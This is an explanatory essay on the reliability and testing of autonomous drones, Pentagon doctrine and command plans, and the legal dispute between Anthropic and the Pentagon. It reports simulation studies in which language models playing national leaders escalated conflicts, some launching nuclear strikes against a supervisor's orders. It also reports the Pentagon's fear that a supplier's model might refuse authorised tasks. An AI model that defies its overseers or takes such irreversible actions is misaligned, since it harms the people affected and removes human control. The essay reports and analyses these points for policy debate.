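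Soldiers who are not confident that a weapon won't turn on them can stay away from it or leave it switched off. If a fully autonomous drone destroys 100 targets per 100 sorties and a last-mile drone destroys 60, the autonomous one destroys more overall only if commanders are willing to use it on more than 60 per cent of the missions they would give the other. They may be unwilling to use it that much because friendly troops will often be close by. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan has written that drones cannot replace a soldier holding ground, Military Times reports.

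Critics also worry that faster weapons could turn a crisis into a war, or a small war into a large one, before leaders understood what was happening. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks, although they chose peaceful actions more often. In a 2025 study, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

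Both studies used models that are now several generations old. A model playing a president in a text simulation also has little in common with a program that recognises tanks, so the studies are better evidence about software that advises commanders than about drones. Drones pose a simpler danger. If two fleets patrol the same border and each returns fire without human approval, one mistaken shot could become a battle within seconds. If success were measured by targets destroyed, that battle would count as a success for whichever side hit more.

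Racing also shortens testing. By the rule of three, an army that halves its testing doubles the highest failure rate it might be accepting unknowingly. Supporters can fairly answer that people also die because of delay. Suppose that a new drone would save 10 soldiers a month, and that six more months of tests would let the army find and fix any flaw that would kill 300. During the delay, 60 soldiers would die whom the drone could have saved. The tests would save 30 lives on average if the chance of such a flaw is 10 per cent, which does not justify the delay, and 90 if it is 30 per cent, which does. But the army will not know the chance before it does the tests.

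### Horowitz's incentive argument in wartime

Michael Horowitz argues that commanders have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, which implies that armies will strike the right balance between assurance and battlefield advantage without outside pressure. He told Schneider that he would consider an autonomous weapon ready when it is at least as good as existing weapons.

Some evidence supports this view. Ukraine needs autonomy more urgently than almost any other country, yet the maker of the "Terminator" drones says Ukrainian rules still forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Bradley also sounds like a commander who would reject a weapon he couldn't rely on.

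But commanders want the best overall result, and in an emergency that may mean accepting a high risk of fratricide. Suppose the enemy has a 30 per cent chance of overrunning a position tonight. An untested gun that fires without approval would cut this to 10 per cent, but has a 2 per cent chance of firing on the defenders. A sensible commander would probably switch it on, following the incentives Horowitz describes, even though it might shoot the defenders.

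Commanders also have to notice a failure before they can object to it. If a unit flies 20 sorties a week with drones that attack their own side once in 1,000 sorties, it will see this happen about once a year, and may blame the enemy, while it sees successful hits every day. Ukraine's ministry gives these hits even more weight by awarding units points for confirmed ones, which they can spend on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace. The points are a very effective way to identify which drones hit their targets, but unless the ministry also deducts points for attacks on friendly forces, a unit could gain by using a drone that hits more enemy targets and also more of its own side.

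The people who choose a weapon may not be the ones it endangers. A battalion that launches drones towards a wood benefits from every enemy vehicle they destroy, but the drones may mostly endanger the battalion next to it.

The US Navy's torpedoes in the Second World War are a discouraging precedent. Submarine crews had every reason to want working torpedoes, and they soon reported that the Mark 14 ran too deep and often failed to explode. The Navy took until late 1943 to fix the main faults, partly because the bureau responsible for the torpedo blamed the crews. In October 1944 a torpedo of another type circled back and sank the USS Tang, the submarine that had fired it.

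Horowitz's argument is therefore a good reason to expect armies to reject weapons that often fail, at least when they have an alternative. The argument is much weaker for rare failures, which commanders may never see, and it gets weaker as a war becomes more desperate.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that full autonomy destroys $G$ more targets per 100 sorties than the best alternative, but causes $F$ more fratricides. If the army considers one fratricide as bad as losing the chance to destroy $C$ targets, its net gain per 100 sorties is

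$$G - CF$$

which falls to zero when $F = G/C$. With 40 extra targets and a cost of 20 targets per fratricide, the gain is gone at two fratricides per 100 sorties. At one per 100, the army is still 20 targets ahead.

This standard is far lower than a guarantee, and an army could realistically test for it. By the rule of three, 150 sorties without a fratricide would be good evidence that the rate is below two per 100, as long as friendly troops were near enough for the drones to make the mistake. Supporters of autonomy are right that a weapon can be worth having long before it can be called safe.

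But the result depends heavily on numbers that people can dispute. If an army valued each fratricide at 400 targets, it would break even at one fratricide in 1,000 sorties and would need 3,000 sorties without one to support that rate. If last-mile guidance improved until full autonomy added only 10 targets, the original cost of 20 targets per fratricide would give a break-even point of one in 200 sorties. A general and a soldier in the trench could also disagree about $C$, the cost assigned to each fratricide, even if they agreed on every measurement.

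The calculation changes again for a whole fleet, such as the 2,000 robots in the earlier example that each flew one mission a day for 50 days. Over those 100,000 missions, full autonomy would destroy 40,000 extra targets. If failures are independent, the expected 100 fratricides would offset 2,000 of those, leaving a net gain equivalent to 38,000 targets.

If the drones share a flaw instead, the average gain is the same, but the army has a 5 per cent chance of 2,000 fratricides in one day. If each fratricide counts as a loss of 20 targets, the total loss would be 40,000 targets, which would wipe out the gain from the whole campaign.

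An army that lost thousands of soldiers to its own drones in a day might also lose the battle, so each fratricide would probably outweigh more than 20 targets. With a 5 per cent chance of such a day, the army breaks even on average if the disaster cancels out the benefit of hitting 800,000 targets, or 400 for each fratricide. That is nearly as many hits as Ukraine's drones made in 2025. The gamble therefore looks reasonable if the army could recover from the disaster, but very bad if it could lose the war as a result.

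An enemy who discovered what triggered the flaw could make the disaster much more likely, and would probably save the trigger for an important battle. If this raised the chance of a shared failure during the campaign from 5 to 50 per cent, the army would break even if the failure were as harmful as missing just 80,000 targets, or 40 per fratricide. The army could limit the damage by flying four designs that share no software, so that one flaw affected 500 drones instead of 2,000. But four designs are more expensive to build, maintain and test.

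### American decisions in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon quietly approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

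The doctrine therefore relies on speed and rivalry, two premises of the argument for less control, but the word "may" leaves the decision open. It also warns the force against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the effects and timing of attacks in their area, which makes it clear whom to blame but does not ensure that anyone can call back a drone.

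The update of Directive 3000.09 would be an obvious place for the missing guidelines. Congress should hear about any changes, even if the public does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the defence secretary must by law notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Until the end of 2029, the secretary must also report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed.

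The Pentagon had already reduced its capacity to measure the risks in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the civilian posts in its independent test office. He said some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. There may have been some duplication, since the armed services run most operational tests themselves and the office oversees them.

Even so, having fewer independent testers will weaken the Pentagon's estimate of a weapon's risks much more than its estimate of the benefits, and the break-even calculation depends on both. Commanders can count destroyed targets without the test office, but they are much less likely to discover a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sorties or only under an unusual combination of conditions.

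On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Project Agincourt, which is planning the command, is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in armour. According to Vincent, the command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win the "cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. Large numbers of cheap drones are a sensible response to the war in Ukraine, but a shared failure would do the most damage in a fleet of this kind if all the drones run the same software.

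The project's leaders are to develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review. The Army plans to speed up its own work so it can field autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run its own operational tests.

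That authority could improve testing, because the people who operate the drones would help to judge them, and a single command could collect records of failures from every service. The command could also ground a whole fleet quickly. But the same commander would be under pressure to field weapons fast while also being in charge of the tests that might delay them. An independent office could check those tests if it had enough staff, but the office is now smaller than it was.

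The command may not take this form. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports signs of resistance from the head of the House Armed Services Committee. The president can create a combatant command without new legislation, but the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may require it. According to Vincent, the project's leaders wrote in their November memo that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

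### The dispute with Anthropic

American agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence and defence work since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

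Anthropic objected to the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons mostly because of reliability. In a public statement, it accepted that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said today's most advanced AI systems were too unreliable to power them. It said it would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians, and that the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on making the systems more reliable. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with.

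The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, should decide among lawful uses. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If that is accurate, the objection was reasonable, because a crew under missile attack cannot wait for a company's approval. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

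On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. In a memo to justify this, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He described the model as a "black box" controlled by a hostile party.

Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed less about the technology than about who should decide. Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models in autonomous weapons. But he said the Pentagon was neither using them that way nor talking about doing so, and he thought the dispute was needless. The Congressional Research Service also found no public evidence that any leading AI model was being used in an autonomous weapon.

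Michael's worry about a black box also supports part of Anthropic's case. If the Pentagon can't tell from testing whether a supplier has altered a model's behaviour, it can't be sure how the model would behave when controlling a weapon. Changing suppliers would not solve this. In court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other black-box AI model, and based its case on whether it could trust the company.

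On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company's ban on autonomous warfare was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

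Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic's challenge to that designation went to a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law applied to its conduct regardless of motive.

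The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

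The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither is likely to settle whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November,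 when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.
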